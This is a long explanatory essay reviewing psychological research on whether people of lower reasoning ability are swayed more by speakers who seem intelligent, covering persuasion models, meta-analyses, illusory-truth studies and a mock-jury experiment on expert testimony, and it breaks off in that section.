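# Are less intelligent people more persuaded by those who seem intelligent? The evidence, and what it means for deference to AI systems

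## What does the question ask, and what would answer it?

Persuasion is the change that a message produces in what someone thinks. Social psychologists have studied it for about a century, and much of their work concerns how much it matters to listeners who is speaking. One old idea in the field is that people who cannot judge an argument for themselves rely on how intelligent the speaker seems, so speakers who seem intelligent most easily persuade the listeners least able to check what they say. The idea matters to courts, which ask jurors to weigh expert testimony, and now to the use of AI systems, which give fluent, confident advice on almost any subject.

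The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The problem often comes with a cruder belief, that people who think less well are easier to influence in general. The Reason magazine article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think* attributes the twentieth-century scares over brainwashing and subliminal advertising to that belief.

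Suppose a town must decide whether to replace the cables of its suspension bridge now or in ten years. At a public meeting an engineer argues that waiting is dangerous, and the argument turns on a calculation of how fast corrosion spreads through a bundle of steel wires. One listener can follow the calculation. Another cares just as much about the bridge and cannot. Now let the same argument come from either of two speakers. The plain one hesitates, reads from notes and mentions no qualifications. The impressive one is a professor who talks quickly and never stumbles. Each listener marks agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and the shift is the speaker's influence. (A real experiment would need many listeners of each kind and would assign speakers at random, since nobody can hear an argument for the first time twice.)

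The professorship and the smooth delivery are source cues: features of the speaker or the delivery that listeners can use in place of judging the argument. Together they make up the speaker's apparent intelligence, which may or may not match the real thing. At least three different claims about the two listeners are in circulation:

- Claim A: less able people are more open to influence from everyone, plain speakers included.
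- Claim B: apparent intelligence adds more persuasion for less able people than for others.
- Claim C: less able people are worse at telling real intelligence from apparent intelligence.

Only claim B addresses the title question. "Less able" here means scoring lower on tests of reasoning. The differences are between group averages, and the groups overlap a great deal, so we can't draw conclusions about any one person from them.

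Claims A and C can both be true while B is false. A would hold without B if listeners who find it hard to think of objections were more easily persuaded by every speaker, however intelligent the speaker seemed. Even A is not obvious, because in William McGuire's model of persuasion a listener must take in a message before accepting it, so low ability can also protect against persuasion. Two listeners might also give the same weight to expertise while only one of them mistakes a rehearsed manner for it, in which case C would hold without B.

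### The test for claim B

The standard way to test claim B is to fit an equation to the shifts:

influence = b0 + b1(ability) + b2(apparent intelligence) + b3(ability × apparent intelligence)

In an invented example, ability is 0 for the less able listener and 1 for the more able one, and apparent intelligence is 0 for the plain speaker and 1 for the impressive one. The less able listener shifts 20 points for the plain speaker and 40 for the impressive one, while the more able listener shifts 15 and 20. Then b0 is 20, the shift when both scores are 0; b1 is −5, the difference that ability makes when the speaker is plain; and b2 is 20, the amount that the impressive manner adds for the less able listener. If these effects only added together, the more able listener would shift 20 − 5 + 20 = 35 points for the impressive speaker. The actual shift is 20, which is 15 points less, so b3 is −15.

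There is a quicker way to the same number. The impressive speaker gains 20 extra points with one listener and 5 with the other, and 5 − 20 = −15. Claim B predicts that b3 is negative. Other invented figures show how A and B come apart:

| Pattern | Less able, plain speaker | Less able, impressive speaker | More able, plain speaker | More able, impressive speaker | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 20 | 40 | 15 | 20 | −15 |
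| A true, B false | 30 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
| B true, A false | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | −20 |

In the bottom row, both listeners shift 20 points on average, so neither is more open to influence overall. But how far the less able listener shifts depends heavily on who is speaking.

So many studies that sound relevant cannot settle claim B. An experiment that varies the speaker's credentials but doesn't measure the listeners' ability shows only whether credentials make a speaker more persuasive. A study that correlates listeners' test scores with opinion change, using a single speaker, is at most evidence about claim A. Studies with the right design also need to be large. With four groups of equal size, the estimate of b3 has twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the estimate of the speaker's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as that effect therefore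 takes four times as many people, so a small study that finds no interaction is weak evidence against B.

Some cues seem to affect everyone about equally. People tend to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before, partly because it is easier to process. The British Psychological Society's research digest reports that researchers studying this "illusory truth" effect found no especially vulnerable subgroup, and that they regard ease of processing as a universal cue that is useful because it usually goes with truth. In the equation, this corresponds to a positive b2 and a b3 near zero.

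### Seeming to know and knowing

Claim C needs a different experiment, because the equation includes how intelligent speakers seem but not how able they are. To test C, researchers must know the speakers' actual ability and include some whose manner is misleading, such as experts who mumble and polished speakers who know little. They can then measure how often listeners pick the more able speaker.

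Goldman's paper explains why this is hard. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputed expert is someone widely believed to have both. A novice who hears two supposed experts disagree could try to judge their arguments directly, by checking whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. But the novice lacks the knowledge of the field needed to check most of the premises. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls this approach extremely unpromising for the same reason: the experts' training gives them too great an advantage.

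The novice is left to judge the speaker. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other doesn't answer the rebuttals, the novice may reasonably take that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He trusts quickness and smoothness much less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject. A novice can also consider how many other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, what each stands to gain and how often each has been right before.

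So relying on who is speaking need not be a mistake. Deference means adopting another's judgment because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons, and a listener who defers to a real professor of engineering about bridge cables will usually do well. Overreliance is a narrower term that means following advice when it is wrong. Even clear evidence for claim B would show only that less able people give more weight to certain cues. Whether they end up with worse opinions depends on how often those cues accompany a correct answer.

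### Two routes to an opinion

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the best-known reason to expect claim B. It describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. Listeners take the central route when they weigh the arguments against what they already know, and the peripheral route when they form an opinion from a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness, without examining the arguments. Most real cases fall between the two. Chaiken (1980) gave a similar account in which listeners use rules of thumb, such as that people generally agree with people they like.

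Petty and Cacioppo's sixth postulate is that cues become relatively more important in persuasion as a listener's motivation or ability to process the arguments falls. A listener who badly wants to get the answer right but cannot follow the reasoning may have to rely on a cue such as the speaker's credibility. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions formed this way to fade sooner and give way more easily to counterarguments, so an effect measured minutes after a speech may be gone within weeks.

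This is a good reason to take claim B seriously, but it doesn't establish B, for two reasons. The first is that cues can matter "relatively" more to people who cannot follow an argument, even if the cues move them no further than they move anyone else. Suppose the professor's manner moves both listeners 10 points, while the argument moves the less able one 5 points and the more able one 30. The manner then accounts for two thirds of the less able listener's shift and a quarter of the more able listener's, but b3 is zero because the manner moves both by the same amount.

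The other gap is between "ability" and intelligence. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* uses "ability" for whatever lets a person think through a particular message at a particular moment, including a clear message, freedom from distraction and knowledge of the topic. A brilliant physicist listening to the engineer over a crying baby has low ability in this sense. The chapter comes closest to discussing intelligence in a passage on child development, which suggests that adults rely less than children on simple rules because they have more knowledge and cognitive skill. An experiment in which background noise makes credentials count for more would support the model, but it would be only indirect evidence about intelligence.

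On this model, a speaker's expertise can act as a cue, but it can also change how hard people think about the message. If a professor's presence makes a capable listener pay closer attention to a poor argument, the professor could be less persuasive than the plain speaker. Petty and Cacioppo built the model partly to explain why expert sources in earlier experiments sometimes increased persuasion, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it.

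### What studies measure in place of intelligence

Psychologists commonly separate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. Fluid intelligence is the closest match to "ability" in claims A, B and C. But few persuasion experiments include a reasoning test, and the substitutes they use are often poor.

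Topic knowledge is the clearest example. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989) gave a story about a soccer game to soccer experts and novices in the third, fifth and seventh grades. Both groups included children with high and low scores on general aptitude. The low-aptitude experts beat the high-aptitude novices on every measure of memory and comprehension, and aptitude made no significant difference among the experts. If people rely less on source cues when they can follow the message, then at a town meeting about repainting a bridge, a bridge painter with modest test scores may be less swayed by how intelligent a speaker seems than a lawyer with high scores.

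Education is closer to intelligence, but the two are hard to separate. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) concludes that schooling raises cognitive ability, that more able people stay in school longer, and that family resources affect both. Years at university may also teach people how experts talk and whom to trust, which could change their response to a professor without any change in their reasoning. Age is a further complication because, according to the same paper, fluid abilities start to decline by middle age while knowledge keeps growing. An older group can therefore have weaker fluid abilities but more knowledge than a younger one.

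The substitute for intelligence that persuasion researchers use most readily is need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. It is a disposition, not an ability. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a teaching page, summarises a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo and colleagues in which students read arguments for a new comprehensive exam. Students high in need for cognition favoured the exam more when the arguments were strong than when they were weak, and those low in it were less sensitive to the difference. *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition* (Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen, 2002) also varied the speaker's style. That is close to the design needed to test claim B, but it measures need for cognition instead of intelligence.

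It is now fairly clear that need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking, is a poor proxy for intelligence. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled decades of studies of these two related traits. The correlation was 0.18 with fluid intelligence, across more than 25,000 people, and 0.26 with crystallized intelligence. If enjoyment of hard thinking and reasoning ability both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 means that of 100 people in the top half for enjoying hard thinking, about 56 are in the top half for reasoning, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A result about people who dislike effortful thinking is therefore very weak evidence about people who reason less well.

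### Reading the results

Persuasion studies report their effects on different scales, two of which are common. One is the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their average). If shifts in the bridge example had a standard deviation of 25 points, the impressive speaker's 20-point gain would be a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, and the 5-point gain would be a d of 0.2, which they call small.

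The odds ratio suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a listener accepts a claim. The odds are the share who accept divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. If 40% accept the claim from the plain speaker and 60% from the impressive one, the odds are 0.67 and 1.5 and the odds ratio is 2.25, although the share who accept is only 1.5 times as large.

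Whether claim B appears to hold can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose the impressive speaker raises acceptance from 20% to 40% among less able listeners, and from 10% to 23% among more able ones. Acceptance rises more in the less able group when measured in percentage points (20 versus 13), but the odds ratio is about 2.7 in both groups, so there is no interaction on that scale.

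## Are less intelligent people easier to persuade in general?

Claim A is that less intelligent people are easier to persuade in general, regardless of who is speaking. Among adults, they probably are, by a modest amount. But the evidence is a handful of experiments, most of them more than half a century old, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect the difference to shrink or even reverse when a message is hard to follow.

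### Taking in a message, then accepting it

The social psychologist William McGuire set out that reason in the late 1960s. In McGuire's model a message has to get through two steps before it changes an opinion. Reception means attending to the message and understanding it. Yielding means accepting what one has understood. A listener who fails at either step stays put, so the chance of influence is the product of the two:

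influence = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Here P(yielding) is the chance that a listener accepts the message once it has got through.

Ability raises the first probability and lowers the second. At the bridge meeting, a more able listener is more likely to follow the corrosion calculation. The same listener is also more likely to notice that the engineer has assumed the worst possible rate of corrosion, and to reject the conclusion for that reason. Some invented numbers show what can happen when the two tendencies meet:

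| Message | Lower ability | Middle ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Simple | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.88 | 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.69 | 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.29 |
| Very hard | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

The moderately hard message influences people of middle ability most, a pattern known as an inverted U. From lower to middle ability, reception doubles and yielding falls by less than a quarter, so influence rises. From middle to higher ability, reception rises by only half and yielding falls by more than half, so influence falls.

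Now suppose the engineer says only that the cables are unsafe and the town should replace them at once. Nearly everyone would understand this, so reception is close to 1 for all three listeners and influence falls steadily as ability rises. Claim A is true for a simple message like this, but false for a lecture full of differential equations, because the less able listeners don't understand enough of it to be persuaded.

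So the model is hard to test, because it predicts neither claim A nor its opposite until someone specifies how difficult the message is. A study that compared only the lowest and highest scorers on the moderately hard message would find no difference, since both come out at 0.27, and would miss the middle group. Researchers need at least three levels of ability to see a curve. They also need to test separately what listeners understood. Otherwise, they can explain almost any result afterwards by adjusting the two probabilities.

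Some evidence supports each step separately. Chaiken cites experiments suggesting that understanding arguments well often helps to change people's opinions, as the reception step implies. Chaiken also cites experiments suggesting that distraction often makes a message more persuasive, because distracted listeners are worse at criticising it. That fits the yielding step, although the effects of distraction are only indirect evidence about intelligence.

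People who use rules of thumb of the kind Chaiken describes can be persuaded by an argument they don't understand. A listener who missed the entire corrosion calculation can still come to favour new cables because the speaker seemed expert. If that happens often, poor comprehension protects people from persuasion less than McGuire's multiplicative model implies.

### What the experiments found

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood (1992) pooled the relevant experiments in a meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*. Influenceability, the subject of claim A, is how much a person's opinion or answer changes in response to others, averaged over speakers and messages. A negative d in their results means that people with higher intelligence scores were influenced less.

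| Outcome | Studies | d | How often a random lower scorer moves more than a random higher scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all studies | 7 | −0.28 | 58% |
| Persuasion, adults | 5 | −0.58 | 66% |
| Persuasion, children | 2 | no effect | about 50% |
| Conformity | 3 | −0.75 | 70% |

The last column assumes that shifts follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If ability made no difference, the figure would be 50%. For persuasion overall, the higher scorer moves more 42 times in 100. If shifts in opinion about the bridge had a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of −0.28 would mean that lower scorers moved 7 points further on average.

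The 95% interval for that overall figure runs from −0.45 to −0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the seven results vary much more than chance would produce, and the average combines five studies of adults at −0.58 with two studies of children near zero. The two children's studies must have carried about half the weight for the average to be −0.28. For adults, −0.58 is probably the better estimate, though it comes from only five studies. Age may not be the real reason for the difference. If the children heard messages that were hard for them, McGuire's model would predict a weaker relation or none, and seven studies are too few to separate the two explanations.

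Conformity means going along with other people's answers. Conformity experiments usually involve no argument to follow, and everyone can grasp that the rest of the group chose B. Reception is therefore close to 1, so the model predicts that influence falls steeply as ability rises. The larger figure of −0.75 fits this prediction, but it comes from only three studies.

Someone who is often wrong has good reason to give other people's answers more weight, so that figure shouldn't be read as a measure of gullibility. Suppose two residents each estimate how many years the cables will last, and both then hear a stranger's estimate. The stranger's estimates are typically off by 10 years, the first resident's by 20 and the second's by 5. If all the errors are independent and none leans high or low, the most accurate way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over the square of its typical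 error. The first resident should then put 80% of the weight on the stranger's number and the second only 20%. The first resident is right to move much further, and an experiment that records only movement can't distinguish this from credulity.

The evidence is also old. The median study dates from about 1967, and we can't assume the gap is the same size now that people have more schooling and can search the web on their phones.

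Only one of the studies could test McGuire's curve. In *Intelligence, Comprehension, and Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly and Rebecca Warren (1976) compared messages that gave supporting arguments with messages that merely stated a position. As McGuire's model predicts, more able listeners were relatively easier to persuade when the message gave arguments and relatively harder when it only stated a position. Chaiken counts the experiment among the evidence that comprehension often helps persuasion. One experiment can't establish the inverted U, but this one suggests that whether claim A holds depends partly on the messages a researcher chooses, and that less able people will look easier to influence when those messages are bare assertions than when they include arguments.

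### Mercier's case against the link

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), argues in Reason that the idea that less sophisticated people are more gullible is mostly wrong. According to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, he believes that people who want to fight disinformation should first stop believing in their own gullibility.

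Mercier argues that people who lose the use of their more sophisticated ways of evaluating messages should become more stubborn rather than more gullible. He rejects the view that persuasion is like an arms race, in which manipulators find better tricks, listeners evolve better defences, and anyone who is exhausted, distracted or lacking in mental acuity will believe almost anything. He instead compares communication to diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus, whereas rats and humans try nearly anything that looks edible, so they also need ways of avoiding poison. Similarly, other primates respond to a narrow range of signals, whereas humans can tell each other about almost anything. Mercier infers that our openness and our vigilance evolved together. If so, a person who loses the more sophisticated mechanisms should fall back on a conservative core that accepts less.

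Some of Mercier's evidence comes from attempts to influence people by wearing down or bypassing their thinking. After the Korean War, 23 of about 4,400 American prisoners, or half a percent, chose to follow their captors to China. Mercier suspects that none of them was a real convert, since they had collaborated in the camps and could expect a court martial at home. The early experiments that seemed to show subliminal advertising works were made up, and the many real ones that followed found no meaningful influence on behaviour.

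The evidence hardest to reconcile with Mercier's view comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and learned a moment later whether each was true or false. Sometimes a tone sounded as the verdict arrived, and they had to press a button, which interrupted their thinking. Participants were later more likely to remember a statement as true if they had been interrupted, whatever the verdict had been. Gilbert concluded that people accept statements by default and need mental effort to reject them.

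Mercier replies that this holds only for statements that connect with nothing the listener knows. People initially reject "soft soap is edible" because they have relevant background knowledge. They also initially doubt a statement such as "John is a liberal", which would tell them something useful if it were false. This is a good reply to Gilbert's general conclusion, but it leaves an exception for unfamiliar subjects, where listeners most need to be able to judge.

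Much of Mercier's case concerns how easy people are to influence on average, while claim A concerns differences between people. A technique that converts only one prisoner in 200 could still convert mostly the less able ones. In Rhodes and Wood's figures, adults with lower intelligence scores were influenced more, which counts against the strong version of Mercier's view, that less sophisticated thinkers are more stubborn.

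The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of Mercier's view. Seven points on a 100-point scale is far from believing anything one hears, and the children's studies found no difference. Mercier's prediction of stubbornness also matches McGuire's model for very hard messages, where people who can't follow an argument can't be persuaded by it. Research on need for cognition offers a hint of the same pattern, although that trait is a poor proxy for intelligence. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, a survey paper, describes people high in this trait as willing to change their opinions in response to persuasive messages.

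Mercier notes that until the Enlightenment, scholars routinely claimed that the masses were too credulous to have political power, and that most of those scholars benefited from keeping power from them. Their self-interest is a reason to check claim A carefully, though it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

### Repetition

In experiments on the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes it seem truer, cognitive ability doesn't appear to protect people. McGuire's reasoning would suggest that it should, because repetition involves no argument to misunderstand.

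The main evidence comes from *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues. In one of their studies, 207 psychology students took a 12-minute test of 45 reasoning problems and then read 20 trivia statements, such as the false statement that Othello was Verdi's last opera. The instructions warned that some statements were false. Five to seven days later, the students judged ten of those statements and ten new ones. They called 64% of the repeated statements true and 42% of the new ones. Two online studies, with 200 and 199 people, used a test of verbal ability and found gaps of 10 and 16 percentage points between repeated and new statements.

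The size of a person's gap did not correlate significantly with ability in any of the three. Pooling them gave a Bayes factor of about 21, meaning the results were about 21 times as likely if ability has no relation to the effect as if it has one.

De keersmaecker and colleagues had reason to expect a larger effect in more able people. A repeated statement feels familiar only if the first reading left a trace in memory, and more able people tend to process and remember more. This is McGuire's reception step in another form. The null result could mean that better memory and better scrutiny cancel out, or that neither matters much here. Reasoning ability may also be of little help with trivia, since people can't work out which opera Verdi wrote last by reasoning alone.

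There is a serious measurement problem, though. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, point out that short experiments measure each person's susceptibility badly. Someone who judges ten old statements and ten new ones can easily show a large gap by luck. They give a formula for reliability, which is 1 when a score contains no noise and 0 when it contains nothing else:

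reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

L is the number of judgments of each kind that each person makes, and γ is the size of the true differences between people relative to the noise in a single judgment. The median γ across 32 studies was 0.41, which gives a reliability of 0.46 when each person makes ten judgments of each kind.

Low reliability shrinks observed correlations. At a reliability of 0.46, a true correlation of −0.20 between ability and the effect would show up as about −0.14, even with a perfect intelligence test. A study of 200 people would miss a correlation of that size about half the time, although the three studies together, with 606 people, would usually detect it. The problem was worse in the student experiment because of the long gap between reading and judging. Zajdler and Schnuerch examined two experiments that tested the same people after different delays, and found that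 γ had fallen to 0.08 and 0.05 after a week. A γ of 0.08 gives a reliability of 0.03, which would leave an experiment little chance of detecting a correlation between the effect and any other measure.

These calculations are only a rough guide, because the formula is meant for rating scales and the ability studies asked for true-or-false answers. Still, the null result seems to be decent evidence that ability gives no strong protection, and weak evidence that it gives none at all.

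People seem to differ in how much repetition sways them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 judgments from 543 people over five sessions, or 200 per person instead of 20. With that much data, they found substantial differences between individuals that behaved like a stable trait. An experiment of the same length with a good reasoning test would answer the question about ability much better than the existing ones do.

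In the newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. They found a standardised effect of 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They describe the effect as robust across differences in cognitive ability, but they base that on earlier research. Their own analysis compared features of the experiments, such as warnings and the delay before the test, so it doesn't settle whether less intelligent people are easier to persuade.

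### Misinformation and knowledge

Ye and colleagues also note that cognitive ability, thinking style and knowledge influence whether people believe misinformation. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* lists cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, among the traits that past research has linked to susceptibility. Cognitive reflection scores correlated 0.36 with verbal ability in one of De keersmaecker and colleagues' samples, so the two overlap but are distinct.

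Such findings are not direct evidence for claim A, because believing a false headline is different from changing one's belief in response to an influence. Suppose one reader rates a false headline's credibility at 50 out of 100 before seeing a friend share it and at 55 afterwards, while another goes from 20 to 25. The first reader believes the headline more, but the friend has influenced both by the same amount. A survey that asks people once can only measure how much they believe. Experiments on repetition compare judgments with and without the influence, so they bear more directly on claim A despite their artificial materials.

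Knowledge may matter more than ability when a message contains arguments. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) looked at how much relevant information people could recall about an issue. They reasoned that people who recall little are less able to evaluate arguments because they have less to check them against. Among people who recalled a lot, the length of a message had little effect on how much their opinions changed.

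Knowledge protects people less reliably against repetition, which makes statements seem truer. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to use correct knowledge they already had when they judged repeated statements. Zajdler and Schnuerch mention that even professional fact-checkers show this effect. They also cite a study in which older adults showed a smaller effect for statements they knew were false, but the usual effect for unfamiliar falsehoods.

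Few newer experiments measure intelligence and then track attitude change, partly because persuasion researchers turned to studying motives. In *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, Briñol and Petty list about two dozen traits that bear on persuasion, from dogmatism to self-esteem, and sort them by the motive behind each, but they include no intelligence test. Rhodes and Wood's seven studies therefore remain the most direct evidence on claim A.

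## Do people who cannot judge an argument rely more on how expert the speaker seems?

Claim B is that a speaker's apparent intelligence does more to persuade less able people than it does to persuade others. Many experiments support a similar claim, that a speaker's expertise usually sways people more when they can't follow an argument or have little reason to try. But nearly all of these experiments changed the situation or compared people with different training. Hardly any researchers have measured the listeners' intelligence, and the one older result that bears directly on claim B suggests the opposite.

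### What the two models predict

In their elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo predict that cues such as a speaker's apparent expertise have relatively more influence when listeners can't or won't examine the arguments. Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model leads to a similar prediction. Working through an argument takes effort, while applying the rule that experts are usually right takes almost none. But the rule is less reliable, because someone who uses it will sometimes accept a bad argument from an expert or reject a good one from an unknown speaker. Chaiken therefore expects people to study the arguments when a mistake would matter to them, and to fall back on rules of thumb, or heuristics, when it wouldn't.

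Both models predict that the professor's title will matter more to a listener who doesn't care about the bridge, or who cares but can't follow the corrosion calculation, than to an interested engineer. Claim B is only about listeners who can't follow the calculation because their reasoning ability is weaker.

In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the administrator was likable. Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, the likable administrator was more persuasive and the number of arguments made no difference. The experiment varied likability rather than apparent intelligence, but the same design can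 be used to study expertise.

### When listeners have little reason to think

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri undergraduates a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam for seniors. Half the students read that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might start in ten years. Half believed the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it was based on a report by a local high school class. The arguments were either strong, with statistics and data, or weak, such as the story of a friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The same man read every version.

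The table shows how much more persuasive the expert source was than the high-school class, and how much more persuasive the strong arguments were than the weak ones. The figures come from averaging the published group means, and a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

| When the exam would start | Advantage of expert source | Advantage of strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.1 | 1.1 |
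| In ten years | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When the exam would affect them, the students responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source, which mattered more when the exam wouldn't affect them. Both models predict this pattern, and psychologists have cited the experiment ever since, but the statistical evidence that the expert's advantage depended on personal relevance is weak. The test gave an F of 3.92, barely above the usual threshold for significance of about 3.91, so slightly different answers from a few students could have made the result non-significant.

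The experiment also varied the students' motivation, not their ability. Every student could presumably have followed the arguments, and Petty and colleagues point out that the two groups knew the same amount about the issue beforehand. So the experiment shows at most that people who don't care about a question rely on a speaker's expertise.

However, how expert the author seemed depended more on the arguments the students heard than on what they had read about the author. The students rated how qualified the author was on an 11-point scale. Strong arguments raised the average rating by 2.7 points, while naming the Carnegie Commission instead of the high-school class as the author raised it by only 1.1.

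Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin argue that people who attend to the arguments may still be following the rule that experts are right, because they use good arguments as evidence that the speaker is an expert. In their study, perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality on attitudes, and tended to account for more of it among people who rated their own expertise low. If they are right, an experiment that varies only the speaker's job title will underestimate how much people defer, because people who seem to be responding to the quality of an argument may partly be responding to how clever it makes the speaker look.

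### When listeners cannot follow the message

Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, came closer to claim B by making a message harder to understand. People read a description of a new product that named either an expert or a novice as its inventor. The first study varied how long people had to read it, and the second varied whether they had background knowledge that made sense of it. The inventor's expertise influenced people's opinions of the product when comprehension was low but made no difference when it was higher.

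Because the researchers controlled reading time and background knowledge, this is good evidence that poor comprehension itself makes people rely more on the speaker's expertise. But even a very able reader understands little in a few seconds, so the result applies to anyone who doesn't understand a message, whatever their intelligence.

Being hard to follow won't necessarily make a speaker seem intelligent, and a pilot study by Ratneshwar and Chaiken suggests it can also backfire. People who couldn't understand a message blamed the source and thought less of the message as a result.

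The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, which pooled 54 sets of data from 18 reports. Each experiment attributed a message to a credible source for some people and to a source without credibility for others, and then measured attitudes at least twice. On average the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 standard deviations straight after the message. The advantage depended on how much the audience probably knew and on whether it already had an opinion:

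| Audience | Low or moderate knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Prior attitude | 0.33 | 0.24 |

People gave the most weight to the source when they were forming an opinion for the first time on a subject they knew little about. According to the heuristic-systematic model, people think only as hard as they need to feel confident, and an existing opinion can make them confident immediately. That would explain why the credible source had a much smaller advantage among people who already had a view. People at a town meeting about bridge cables are probably closer to those in the top row, since few residents have a settled opinion on corrosion.

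Kumkale and colleagues conclude that low ability or motivation increases reliance on the source only when people have no prior attitude. They base this on a statistically significant difference among people without a prior attitude (0.75 versus 0.46) and a nonsignificant one among people with a prior attitude (0.33 versus 0.24). But this doesn't establish that the two differences, 0.29 and 0.09, differ from each other. The published intervals imply that the gap of 0.20 between them has a standard error of about 0.15. If the true differences were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. Knowledge may therefore reduce reliance on the source in both groups, with an effect that is harder to see among people who already have opinions.

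The influence of the source also faded quickly. Among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge, its advantage fell from 0.75 to 0.35 by the second measurement, about two weeks later on average. Messages that named no source lost only 0.07 of their effect. This supports Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that opinions formed from cues fade sooner.

In these data, the source's advantage among people with prior attitudes was about the same on topics of low personal relevance (0.31) as on topics of high relevance (0.33). Only two sets of data covered people without prior attitudes on relevant topics, too few to tell whether relevance mattered for them. So the meta-analysis doesn't show the pattern that Petty and colleagues found in Missouri, although it compares different experiments, which varied in much besides relevance.

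The same weakness affects the result for knowledge. Two coders estimated listeners' knowledge for each experiment as a whole, from the topic and the researchers' descriptions, without any test of what each listener knew. Everyone in an experiment therefore received the same knowledge code, however much they differed. The result compares audiences facing obscure topics, such as peace talks between two unfamiliar countries, with audiences facing familiar ones.

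### Expert witnesses and difficult words

The most natural experiment to cite for claim B took place in a mock courtroom. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) examined what jurors do when they can't understand an expert witness. This matters in practice because experts testify often. A survey they cite of 529 civil trials found expert testimony in 86% of them, with an average of nearly four experts per trial.

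The researchers recruited 54 adults near Princeton, New Jersey, to act as mock jurors, 40 through newspaper advertisements and 14 from a retirement community. The jurors watched an hour-long video of an invented trial, based on real cases, in which a man claimed that exposure at work to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. His employer admitted the exposure but denied that it had caused the cancer. One professor testified for each side.

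Only the testimony of the plaintiff's expert changed. In the simple version he spoke of "several different forms of liver disease" in animals, and in the complex version he instead said "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed equivalent information. The expert's credentials also varied. He had either degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a biology journal, or degrees from obscure institutions, a post at a large state university and far fewer publications. Even with the weaker credentials he was a professor with a doctorate, so the contrast was smaller than that between the Carnegie Commission and a high-school class. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in complex language.

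| Testimony for the plaintiff | Expert's credentials | Jurors who sided with the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | High | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Moderate | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | High | 64% | 53% |
| Simple | Moderate | 83% | 70% |

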